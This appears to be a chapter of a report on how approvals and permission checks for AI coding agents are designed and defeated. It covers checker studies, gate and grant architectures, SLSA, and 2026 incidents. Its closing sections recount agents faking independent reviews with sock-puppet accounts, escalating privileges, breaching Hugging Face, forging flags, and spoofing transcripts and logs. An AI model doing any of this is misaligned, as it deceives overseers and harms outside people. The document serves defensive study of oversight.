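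In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through newer versions of three products in the autumn. The automated checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 80 per cent in Alibaba's Qwen Code. None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

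The checkers often lacked the information they needed to recognise an out-of-scope action. For 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule that made the action wrong was neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating whose objects the agent could change, and where, the checkers' miss rates on the same recorded actions fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts.

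Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage of the check, which Claude Code treats as a block. False denials also rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions.

A human approver has an advantage here, because the person who asked for the clean-up knows whose files they meant. None of these experiments measures how well people use that knowledge, since Anthropic's testers judged an obviously bad command and Yan's participants worked from an assigned scenario. Users may help more by stating what they know in the request than by using it at the approval prompt. One sentence at the start improved both the agent's choices and the checker's decisions, and it doesn't rely on the user paying attention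 hours later.

Even with explicit limits, Codex's checker approved 16 out-of-scope actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised. The checker rates how well the user authorised an action separately from how much damage it could do, and it usually approved these actions because the damage seemed small or reversible.

### What the automated approver sees

The classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or, in most cases, the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the explanations are withheld because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier that a target was its own or that the user had already agreed. The results may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

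This keeps the evidence, as well as the approver, separate from the agent. If the classifier relied on the agent's account of why a deletion was safe, the agent would be helping to produce its own approval, much as Crundwell's invoices helped produce a clean audit. When Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's messages and the command results, it became worse at catching actions that went too far. When it saw only the actions, it caught the most but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

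The version of the classifier that Anthropic chose missed 17 per cent of 52 real overreaching actions, and blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

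Withholding command results from a checker can make it miss out-of-scope actions. If an agent cancels job 4127, for example, the command doesn't show who owns the job, though an earlier result may. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with a common checking procedure that they ran on nine models. When the checkers were given the limits but no command results, they missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they saw the results.

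A checker can work without the agent's explanation, but it often needs the command's result. Anthropic now gives its classifier some facts directly from the source. Before a command that might destroy unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. Codex's checker can run its own read-only queries.

When one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything in them looks authorised, even if the user didn't ask for it. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare them with what the user wanted. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

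### The agent as its own approver

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents decided to take 143 out-of-scope actions, all of which would have gone ahead if the agent's own decision had been enough. This doesn't show whether the agents would have approved the actions if asked to review them, since a model may object on reflection to a plan it was ready to carry out.

Qwen Code gives a rough idea of how a checker performs when it runs on the same model as the agent, since both used Qwen 3.7 Max. The checker blocked seven of the 35 out-of-scope actions and 15 of the 49 authorised ones. It rejected some of the agent's proposals, but it was at least as likely to block an authorised action as an out-of-scope one.

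These results can't settle the narrower question of whether a model is more lenient towards its own work than towards another's. Qwen Code's checker missed a smaller share than Codex's, which ran on a different model from its agent, but each checker judged a different set of actions. A proper test would show a model identical actions and vary only whether that model or another had proposed them. Anthropic's comparison of what the classifier reads comes closest, because it shows that a checker does worse when it can see the agent's messages and command results. But Anthropic doesn't report the size of the effect, and it changed both kinds of evidence together. The case against self-approval therefore rests more on the agent having already decided to act than on measured favouritism.

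### Settings that a repository can change

An agent that can't approve its own actions might still weaken the checks on them. Many of Claude Code's settings can be stored in files inside the project, where the agent works and where an outside contributor could also add them. The checks would be worthless if settings in those files could turn them off.

| Setting in the project's own files | Effect |
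|---|---|
| Start in bypass mode | Ignored, and the session starts in Manual mode |
| Start in auto mode | Ignored, and the session uses the product's built-in default |
| Start in a mode that accepts file edits without asking | Takes effect |
| Exceptions to the classifier's rules | Ignored |
| Instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance for the agent | Both the agent and the classifier read them |

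Anthropic explains that the classifier ignores exceptions from these files because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. Users can add exceptions in their own settings, outside the project. An organisation can also forbid an action through central rules that neither the user nor the classifier can override.

In two of the rows, a project can still influence which mode a session starts in. It can start sessions in the mode that accepts edits, which also allows common file commands, including deletion, inside the working directory. It can also request auto mode, and although that request is not granted, by the documentation's order of precedence it still overrides a user's personal preference for Manual mode. The session then uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode for most interactive sessions.

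The classifier's standard rules also block Claude from approving its own pull request, merging one that no human has approved, disabling automated checks, or sending keystrokes to its own interface to change its permissions. A user's explicit instruction can override most of the standard blocks, so an organisation that wants a firm rule needs to set it centrally.

### Approving a pull request that Copilot wrote

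GitHub lets the person who asked Copilot for the work approve the pull request but doesn't count that approval towards the required number, so somebody else must approve it too. This ensures an independent review, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. The rule doesn't protect a project that requires no approvals.

The person who approves a pull request may no longer have to be a human. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's review count as a required approval. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New changes cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human reviewer's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's coding agent.

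Neither announcement states whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the approval requirement on Copilot's own pull request. If it can, a project that requires one approval could bar the employee who set the task from approving the pull request but accept approval from another instance of Copilot. This wouldn't necessarily break the formal rule, provided the platform starts the reviewer and neither the employee nor the builder controls its instructions. But allowing repeated requests for a new review would still be a risk, because an automated checker's verdict can change between attempts. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 24 out-of-scope actions through Claude Code's default checker three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

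### How much an approval is worth

An approval is useful as evidence if an approver gives it more readily to acceptable actions than to unacceptable ones. Bayes' rule turns this into a number:

odds of acceptable after approval = odds before × P(approve | acceptable) / P(approve | unacceptable)

The last fraction is the factor by which an approval should raise confidence. A factor of one means the approval carries no information.

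| Approver and situation | Acceptable actions approved | Unacceptable actions approved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, obvious danger | at most 100% | 86% | at most 1.2 |
| Auto mode, same commands | at most 100% | 11% | at most 9.1 |
| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 94% | 40% | 2.3 |
| Claude Code's checker, limits unstated | 63% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Codex's checker, limits unstated | 90% | 93% | 1.0 |
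| Qwen Code's checker, limits unstated | 69% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Claude Code's checker, limits stated | 98% | 8% | about 12 |
| Codex's checker, limits stated | 97% | 20–26% | about 4 to 5 |
| Qwen Code's checker, limits stated | 98% | 20% | about 5 |

The studies used different actions, so we can't use these factors to rank the approvers. They show that neither people nor models approve actions reliably in every situation. Approval from a separate model that doesn't know the limits can be as uninformative as approval from a tired person.

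A human who approves without reading has a factor of exactly one, because they approve whatever the agent asks for and the agent alone determines what gets through. The log shows two parties, which satisfies a rule that compares accounts, but only the agent has made a judgement. Such a person may still matter for accountability, but they don't count as a separate approver for catching mistakes.

Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of important infrastructure, and recommends that users check high-stakes production changes themselves. Auto mode also falls back on a person when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That person then has to deal with an agent that has been blocked repeatedly, and may be least attentive after a long session. But prompts are rare in auto mode, so people might find them easier to take seriously.

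An organisation can test whether its approvers read the prompts by occasionally replacing a prompt's text with a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting the refusals. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this checks people's work without relying on their own account of it. If nearly everyone approves the dangerous commands, the organisation should stop counting approvals as a control. It should give the decision to a checker that has been given the limits of the task, and leave people only the few decisions they will read.

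## Architectures that keep agents from issuing their own credentials

Careful approval achieves little if the agent can change the action afterwards or reuse the approval. Some newer systems therefore prevent the agent from issuing approvals and tie each approval to one exact action. Jing built such a system and measured how much it stopped at each stage of construction.

### Four roles and a one-shot approval

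Jing divides the handling of each action among four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate allows or blocks them, an executor carries them out, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program that applies 17 fixed rules, so its decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action or how persuasively the model argued for it.

The prototype controls files and commands on a Windows computer. Suppose the shop adds deployment to the operations it covers and gives the deployment token to the executor instead of the agent. The refund change would then go live in five steps:

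1. The agent puts the finished release in a holding area and submits a request with fixed fields: the operation ("deploy"), the full path of the release file and the name of the live service. Because the request isn't a free-form command, the gate doesn't have to work out what a line of code would do.
2. The gate compares the request with its rules and answers allow, ask or deny. "Ask" means that a person must approve on the spot, and silence counts as a refusal.
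3. The gate also records a digest of the release file, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different digest.
4. The executor computes the digest again from the file it is about to deploy. If the two digests match and nobody has used the approval before, it deploys the file and records the approval as used.
5. The auditor reads the log of requests, decisions and results on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The agent can't write to the log, the rules or the gate's own code.

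This is a one-shot approval, which covers one exact action and works once. If the agent corrects even a single line after the approval, it has to ask again. The digest has much the same effect as Nash and Poland's invoice system, which could cancel an earlier check when somebody changed the invoice. Jing limited approvals to one exact action and a single use only after tests showed the need for both limits. The first version took a digest of the request but not of the file, so an agent could get approval for one file and substitute another. A later version still accepted some approvals a second time.

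The agent takes no part in producing the approval, so the design meets the formal rule for gating artifacts, provided that the person who answers an "ask" isn't the one who set the task. But a matching digest proves only that the approved file is the one that went live. If the gate requires passing tests for deployment and the agent wrote those tests, a misreading of "one refund per purchase" will still reach customers, even though the record of its approval is complete and accurate.

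### What each stage stopped

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised dangerous actions, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing rules file. Jing ran them on eight versions of the system. The most complete version also ran inside a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files a program can change.

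| Version | Disguised attacks that got through (of 117) | Openly dangerous actions that got through (of 74) | Legitimate tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that reads commands as text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, with the digest check just before execution | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside the sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

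The first column leaves out five disguised attacks that couldn't have run on any version. The simple gate stopped 64 of the 115 attacks that succeeded without it, and the full design stopped another 15. The sandbox then cut successful attacks from 36 to nine, but it would restrict the agent's programs in the same way if one party held all four roles. No version had the sandbox without the gate, so the benchmark can't show how much the gate would add to a good sandbox.

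The checks on approvals worked better against the attacks they were meant to stop. With the digest check before execution, the system blocked 90.3 per cent of the 31 attacks on approvals, up from 61.3 per cent without it. In a live test, two of seven altered actions deleted a decoy file before Jing added the check, and none ran afterwards. Making each approval single-use raised the share of reused approvals that the system blocked from 77.8 to 100 per cent.

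Jing counts every "ask" as if the action had gone ahead, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. An attentive person would stop some of these actions, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so the assumption doesn't seem very harsh.

The 7.7 per cent needs more caution because it comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, not the sandbox itself. Jing later actually ran 94 of the disguised attacks, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those 66, or 7.6 per cent, had an effect. The similarity between the two percentages doesn't show that the model was accurate, because it had predicted 3 per cent for those 66 attacks and none of the five was an attack it expected to succeed. One of the five was a genuine escape, which was possible because the sandbox restricted deletion less thoroughly than writing. A comparison with the sandbox switched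 on and off is stronger evidence that it works. Of 88 attacks that Jing could run both ways, 45 succeeded only when it was off.

The sandbox also accounts for the six legitimate tasks that the complete system refused, all of which the gate had allowed. The gate's rules permitted work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox let the agent write only in its current working folder, so it blocked actions that the gate had approved. Matching the folders that the two allow might remove much of the 11.1 per cent refusal rate.

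A simpler approach is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations, but this figure counts requests for approval as permission, so some of those answers followed the instruction. A model's five answers to the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model, whereas the gate gives the same answer to the same action as long as its rules and records stay the same.

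Jing, who works alone, designed both the system and the benchmark. The benchmark stayed fixed, but Jing used its results to fix faults in the system, so the final scores cover only attacks that the system had already been tested against. A determined attacker would look for new ones. The benchmark also has no case in which two agents cooperate.

One of those faults was that the log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once. About 10 per cent of the records disappeared with two programs and about 31 per cent with eight. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses, but writes then took about four and a half times as long. A log can evidently be incomplete even when the agent is kept away from it, so an organisation with many agents would need to test separately for lost records.

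### Showing the approver the real action

A person cannot tell from a digest what an action does, so they have to rely on a readable description. If the agent writes that description, it may mislead the person, and the digest will then securely tie their approval to an action they did not mean to approve.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. European rules already require something similar for remote payments. The code that authorises a payment must be linked to the amount and the recipient, and the customer must see both.

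Few products meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In four of the eight systems they could test for this, an action could be altered between approval and execution. Google disclosed a related flaw in its Agent Development Kit in July 2026. According to the company's advisory (NVD, *CVE-2026-18236*, 2026), an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge a confirmation, partly because the toolkit didn't compare the confirmation with the original request.

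Kodathala and colleagues propose a design in which a separate server, out of the agent's reach, converts each action into a standard description and uses that description to write the approval message. The user's phone signs the digest of the description, and the server runs only the action it has stored. The agent can add an explanation, which appears in a box marked as untrusted.

Fifteen language models acted as approvers in a test of the message. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98 per cent when they read the server's. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though placeholder text in the test materials caused most of those refusals. No people took part, so the study can't show how much a better message would help a tired employee.

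Confirming requests on a second device had no measurable benefit over confirming them through trusted software on the agent's own computer. An agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still got a harmful one approved 45 to 60 per cent of the time, despite limits on how many it could send.

### When the approval is used up but the action isn't finished

An approval that can be used only once creates a problem when a computer crashes. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which an approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact request. A gate near the agent's tools checks the outgoing request against the pass and marks the pass as used before releasing the request.

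The gate will therefore release the request at most once, but this doesn't guarantee that the action happens exactly once. If the computer crashes after the gate marks the pass as used but before the request leaves, the record shows a permitted action that never happened. If it crashes just after the request leaves, the action may have happened without anyone knowing, and a fresh pass could repeat it. As with the shop's double refund, the service that receives the request has to catch the repeat, because only it can reliably recognise one. Wang also notes that two gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass.

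The checks are fast. Wang measured them on 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's cloud, running between one and 32 at once. When the system requested each pass at the last moment, 95 per cent of the checks finished within 25 milliseconds at the lightest load and within 334 milliseconds at the heaviest. Getting passes in advance cut this to about 10 milliseconds, but the whole job took longer because the prepared uploads had to wait their turn. Either delay is trivial for an agent that works for minutes or hours. The main drawbacks of machine-issued approvals are more likely to be wrongful refusals and the work of writing good rules.

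### Permissions that agents can pass on

Asking a person to sign every action isn't practical for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a mandate, a statement that a person signs in advance. The mandate names the agent's credential, the services where the agent may use it, the actions it permits, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. Each request records whether the agent is relying on the mandate or on a person's approval of that specific action, so a gate can require specific approval for serious actions.

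The mandate also specifies whether the agent may delegate. This matters because an agent without permission to do something could otherwise create another agent that has it. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system built at Amazon that prevents this. A person writes the first agent's grant, which lists what it may do. An agent can issue grants to the agents it starts, its children, but never to itself. When an agent starts a child, the system checks that

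grant(child) ⊆ grant(parent)

and refuses any request that goes further. The agent can't write to the records that hold its own grant. If the shop's agent has no right to deploy, it therefore can't get that right by starting a helper and asking the helper to deploy.

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. Eisenach and colleagues proved that authority can't grow as agents start further agents, except that child agents legitimately receive some access to their ancestors' own branches and mail. The proof no longer applies once a person issues a new grant partway down the tree of agents, and it covers only particular checks in the code. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but haven't proved, that these checks together make the system secure. They don't claim that an agent will use its permitted powers sensibly.

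L3M also separates writing a program from running it. Software projects often keep a file of commands that build the program. An agent may edit this file, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a digest of what they approved, so any edit cancels it. For programs that agents produce, Eisenach and colleagues suggest using two agents. A builder writes and compiles the program but can't run it, and a runner can run it but can't change it.

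Operators can choose this arrangement, but L3M doesn't require it. The arrangement is also weaker when a single parent starts both agents and passes the program from one to the other, because the parent then directs the whole job, much like the orchestrator that starts both a builder and its reviewer. L3M still limits the parent's total power, and a hostile instruction that reaches only the builder can't make the runner do anything. But the runner doesn't independently judge whether the program is any good.

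A second model, which has no tools, judges actions that L3M can't undo and that no grant has limited in advance. The system starts this reviewer, so the agent can't choose it or write its standing instructions. However, the reviewer reads the agent's stated reason, which Anthropic's classifier deliberately doesn't see, and the agent can defend its plan if the reviewer objects. When the agent did so, the reviewer called the action safe about nine times in ten. The agent may have supplied facts that the reviewer lacked or merely persuaded it, and the results don't distinguish between the two. If they still disagree, a person decides, and if nobody is present, the system refuses the action by default.

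To protect agents from hostile text, L3M can also give a web page to a fresh agent that has no powers and accept only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. The reply can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. This protects the main agent well against orders written into a page, but it would help much less with code review, because a builder who wants a false approval needs only a "yes".

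Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. All the agents used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| System | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes refused | 43.2% | 107.3 |
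| L3M with a shell and review, unresolved disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |

A shell lets an agent run almost any command. Without it, the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit beforehand. Eisenach and colleagues emphasise that the agent completed about two thirds as many tasks with these tools as with the shell. It had just over half as many successful attempts, 18 against 34. Review had no clear effect on success, but each attempt used roughly 85 per cent more model calls and 50 per cent more tokens. The gap between L3M and Claude Code shouldn't be attributed to restricting authority, since nobody had tuned L3M's instructions and Claude Code's shell could also reach the internet.

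### Documents that agents treat as instructions

Tests and approvals both depend on a statement of what the shop wants. If the agent can edit the refund policy and changes "one refund per purchase" to "one refund per order", a fresh instance that writes tests from the policy will test for the wrong rule.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store for such documents that applies segregation of duties to publishing. Each new version starts as a draft, and agents receive only published versions. Only a person or program with the Reviewer role for that document can publish a version, and Reviewers can't publish versions they wrote themselves. The interface through which every program changes a document's status enforces these rules, so a modified app can't skip them.

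The rule applies only in "governed" mode. In the default "ungoverned" mode, the system approves each new document as soon as somebody creates it. That is reasonable for one person's notes, but a company that used ContextNest with the default setting would have no separation. The rule also compares identities, typically email addresses, and Sulpovar and colleagues leave protection against impersonation to other systems.

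They also have not tested whether the rule stops anyone. Their experiments tested whether agents receive the current version of a document. On 30 questions designed so that an outdated version would mislead an ordinary search, answers based on the governed store passed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for answers based on the search. This supports tracking versions but has little bearing on who should approve them.

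### Signed build records and two human reviewers

Even before AI agents, software companies could not always trust the evidence behind a release, because an intruder with a developer's password could publish a harmful program under the company's name. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard that grades how well a project protects against this.

SLSA's *Build* track concerns provenance, a record of what built a package, from which source code and by what process. At Level 1 the record only has to exist, and it is trivial to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so developers no longer produce the evidence about their own packages. At Level 3 the service must also keep its signing key away from the build steps that developers write. Otherwise a developer could add a step that uses the key to sign a false record.

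SLSA describes Level 2 as a deterrent to people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired for evading the controls. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so Level 3 is the safer minimum where an agent can edit the build steps. At Level 3, the gate in the refund example could reject any release the agent built on its own machine or from code other than the merged version. The record still wouldn't show whether the code pays refunds correctly.

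Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a *Source* track for source code. Level 4 of this track requires two trusted people to agree to every change in a protected part of the project. They must approve the final version, including anything the author altered during the review, and their approval doesn't carry over if somebody moves the change to another project or branch. These conditions resemble Jing's one-shot approval, though in SLSA people make the judgement and the platform enforces it.

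SLSA requires two trusted people, whom it defines as humans, to agree to a change. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. A change that an agent uploads under its own account therefore needs two human reviewers, while a colleague's change needs only one. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot is similar. But if an employee uploads the agent's work as their own, it needs only one reviewer, even if the employee hasn't read it.

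SLSA also lets an organisation allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two reviewers. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates a project's components, and programs that copy code between projects. The exception requires that no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. That works for a program whose behaviour depends on its code, but a coding agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt. One employee may write that prompt, so the agent could meet the condition while that employee decides what it does. An organisation that gives an agent this exception should apply the condition to the agent's instructions too.

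### Who can change the issuer

All these designs keep the agent from issuing its own approval during normal work, but they differ in who could change or replace the issuer.

| Approval or record | Who issues it | Who uses it | Who can change the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing's one-shot approval | The policy gate, with a person for "ask" | The executor, on the agent's behalf | Whoever administers the gate and its rules |
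| L3M grant | A person for the first agent, then each parent for its children | The agent that receives it | The person at the top, and a parent for the agents below it |
| L3M build approval | A person | The agent that runs the build | Whoever controls that person's account |
| ContextNest publication | A Reviewer other than the author | Agents that read the document | Whoever can edit the list of Reviewers or switch the mode |
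| SLSA build provenance | The build service | Anyone who checks a package before using it | Whoever runs the build service |
| SLSA two-person review | Two trusted people | Whoever merges the change | The project's administrators |

The last column matters for agents because the settings that define an issuer may be in files the agent can edit, as with Claude Code's project settings. ContextNest keeps its list of Reviewers in a file alongside the documents, so an agent with direct access to that folder could add a second identity of its own. Sulpovar and colleagues designed the system to make tampering detectable and leave prevention to other controls.

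SLSA lets administrators change the rules, but it requires evidence that a control has been in force continuously. If an administrator switches off two-person review for an afternoon, the project has to restart its claim of continuous protection from a later version. A similar record of changes to an agent's approval rules would let an auditor see which approvals the agent obtained while the rules were weaker.

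Eisenach and colleagues see the same danger in letting agents improve L3M itself. A change that breaks one of L3M's proved guarantees won't build, but an agent could avoid this by editing the guarantee. They therefore want someone other than the agent to hold the specification and the criteria for judging its work.

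## Incidents in which agents made credentials, reviewers and records

The attacks in Jing's benchmark were staged, but in July 2026 agents in two security evaluations devised their own attacks on real people and companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one evaluation and OpenAI ran the other. Both have published accounts, and outside investigators examined what OpenAI's agents did.

### A reviewer who didn't exist

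To compare two simulated computer networks, AISI had agents attack them in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 seems to have wrongly believed that a public project on GitHub was connected to its task. It created a GitHub account and opened a pull request containing malicious code. Only the project's maintainers could approve the change, so the agent tried to persuade them. It researched who they were, emailed them under invented names, and created a second account to endorse the code.

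Another GitHub user then warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Using its second account, it claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and it used the first account to thank the second for the independent verification. A diagram summarising the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

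The agent evidently understood that a review counts for more when it comes from somebody else, and it faked an independent review. AISI can't yet say when the agent knew it was dealing with real people and when it believed they were part of a test.

The false review failed because the second account could not approve anything. The maintainer, who could, refused the change. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the user who gave the warning ran the code in an isolated container, where the agent briefly gained full control and looked for GitHub credentials but found none. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

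The agent also forged an approval for other agents to read. It left a message that looked like a bot's, claiming that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. A maintainer would know whether this was true, but an agent that picked up the job from the project's web page might not, unless it checked GitHub's own record of approvals.

One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Each run was supposed to be separate, but the accounts still worked after the agent that created them had stopped.

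AISI found out because its security team noticed traffic passing through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

### One credential shared by many agents

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent has to turn a specified flaw in a piece of software into a working attack on a copy of that software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they could install software packages from an internal store that ran on a product called Artifactory.

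OpenAI's technical report explains that many agents used the same credential to fetch packages. On 26 June, agents combined this credential with a previously unknown flaw in the package store's software to obtain administrator rights. One agent then used those rights to create a lasting account. Administrator access depended on a token, which the store accepted because it had issued the token itself.

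A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents kept their access until 5 July, when OpenAI investigated an outage caused by their heavy traffic. OpenAI found the unauthorised account, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the store without the shared credential and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

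That closed only one route, and on 13 July agents stole the key that the new store used to sign access tokens, which let them issue their own administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

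On the RGL250, a bank manager with two identities looked like two people. The problem is reversed when many agents share a credential, because they look like one user and a system that relies on the credential can't apply any rule about who did what. Giving each agent a separate, limited grant, as in L3M, would have avoided this, though it might not have stopped an agent from exploiting the flaw.

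The agents started their break-in at Hugging Face with credentials that belonged to its users and were already exposed online, so they didn't need administrator rights over OpenAI's store. One agent found 14 of these credentials on 10 July and posted them for the others.

### Forged proof of success

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the agents' activity from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

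To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must return a "flag", a string that it should be able to read only after breaking into the target. The flag is a gating artifact because the scorer uses it as proof of the attack. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July and within hours had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. Any agent could then compute the correct flag without attacking its target. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag because it didn't check how the agent had got it.

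The agents didn't know this. They had read the benchmark's published paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. So hundreds of them spent days trying to fake evidence for a check that OpenAI never ran.

Some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and placed them in the package store, hoping that the evaluation would load them. Neither investigation found that it did. Other agents tried to learn how the scorer worked. An agent stops running once it submits an answer, so it can't watch its own scoring. To get around this, agents left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. They recruited others that had little budget left, asking them to submit early and trigger these reports. Some recruits accepted that this would probably make them fail their own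 task.

Agents also found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues saw this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they had. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious tests. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". They may have missed more convincing forgeries.

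Agents had less success altering records of what had already happened. Many tried to delete evidence that they had already seen the computed flag, but the transcripts didn't come from the log files they could reach. Some realised this and edited the files anyway.

A log that the surrounding system writes is normally better evidence than an agent's own report. But these agents had gained control of part of the system that carried out their commands and returned the results, so they helped produce the transcript of their own actions. An organisation that relies on automatic logs needs to prevent agents from controlling the logging, and ideally to keep a second record somewhere else.

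OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they think a scorer that checked for cheating would have read transcripts of the same kind. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI doesn't explain this. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

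### Permission from other agents

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents developed their own system of approvals, in which an agent could claim a shared resource, ask others to hold off, veto a plan or tell another agent to go ahead.

These approvals sometimes restrained the agents. One agent, which had access to a stranger's email credentials, asked the board for consent to write to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Another time, an agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, so it took their silence as consent and went ahead. Jing's design treats silence as a refusal.

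On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without verifying the signature. Even a valid signature would have shown only which agent sent the message, and no agent had the authority to approve an attack.

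The agents also became less independent as they worked. OpenAI had started them in separate containers with many different tasks, so at first none controlled another. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting messages. An agent with a large budget became a coordinator, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

Suppose OpenAI had appointed one of these agents on 7 July to review another's work. The reviewer would have satisfied the formal rule for gating artifacts, since the agent under review had no part in starting or instructing it. By 10 July, both might have been taking assignments from the same coordinator. Agents that are independent when an organisation starts them may not stay independent, so the organisation also has to block or watch the channels between them.

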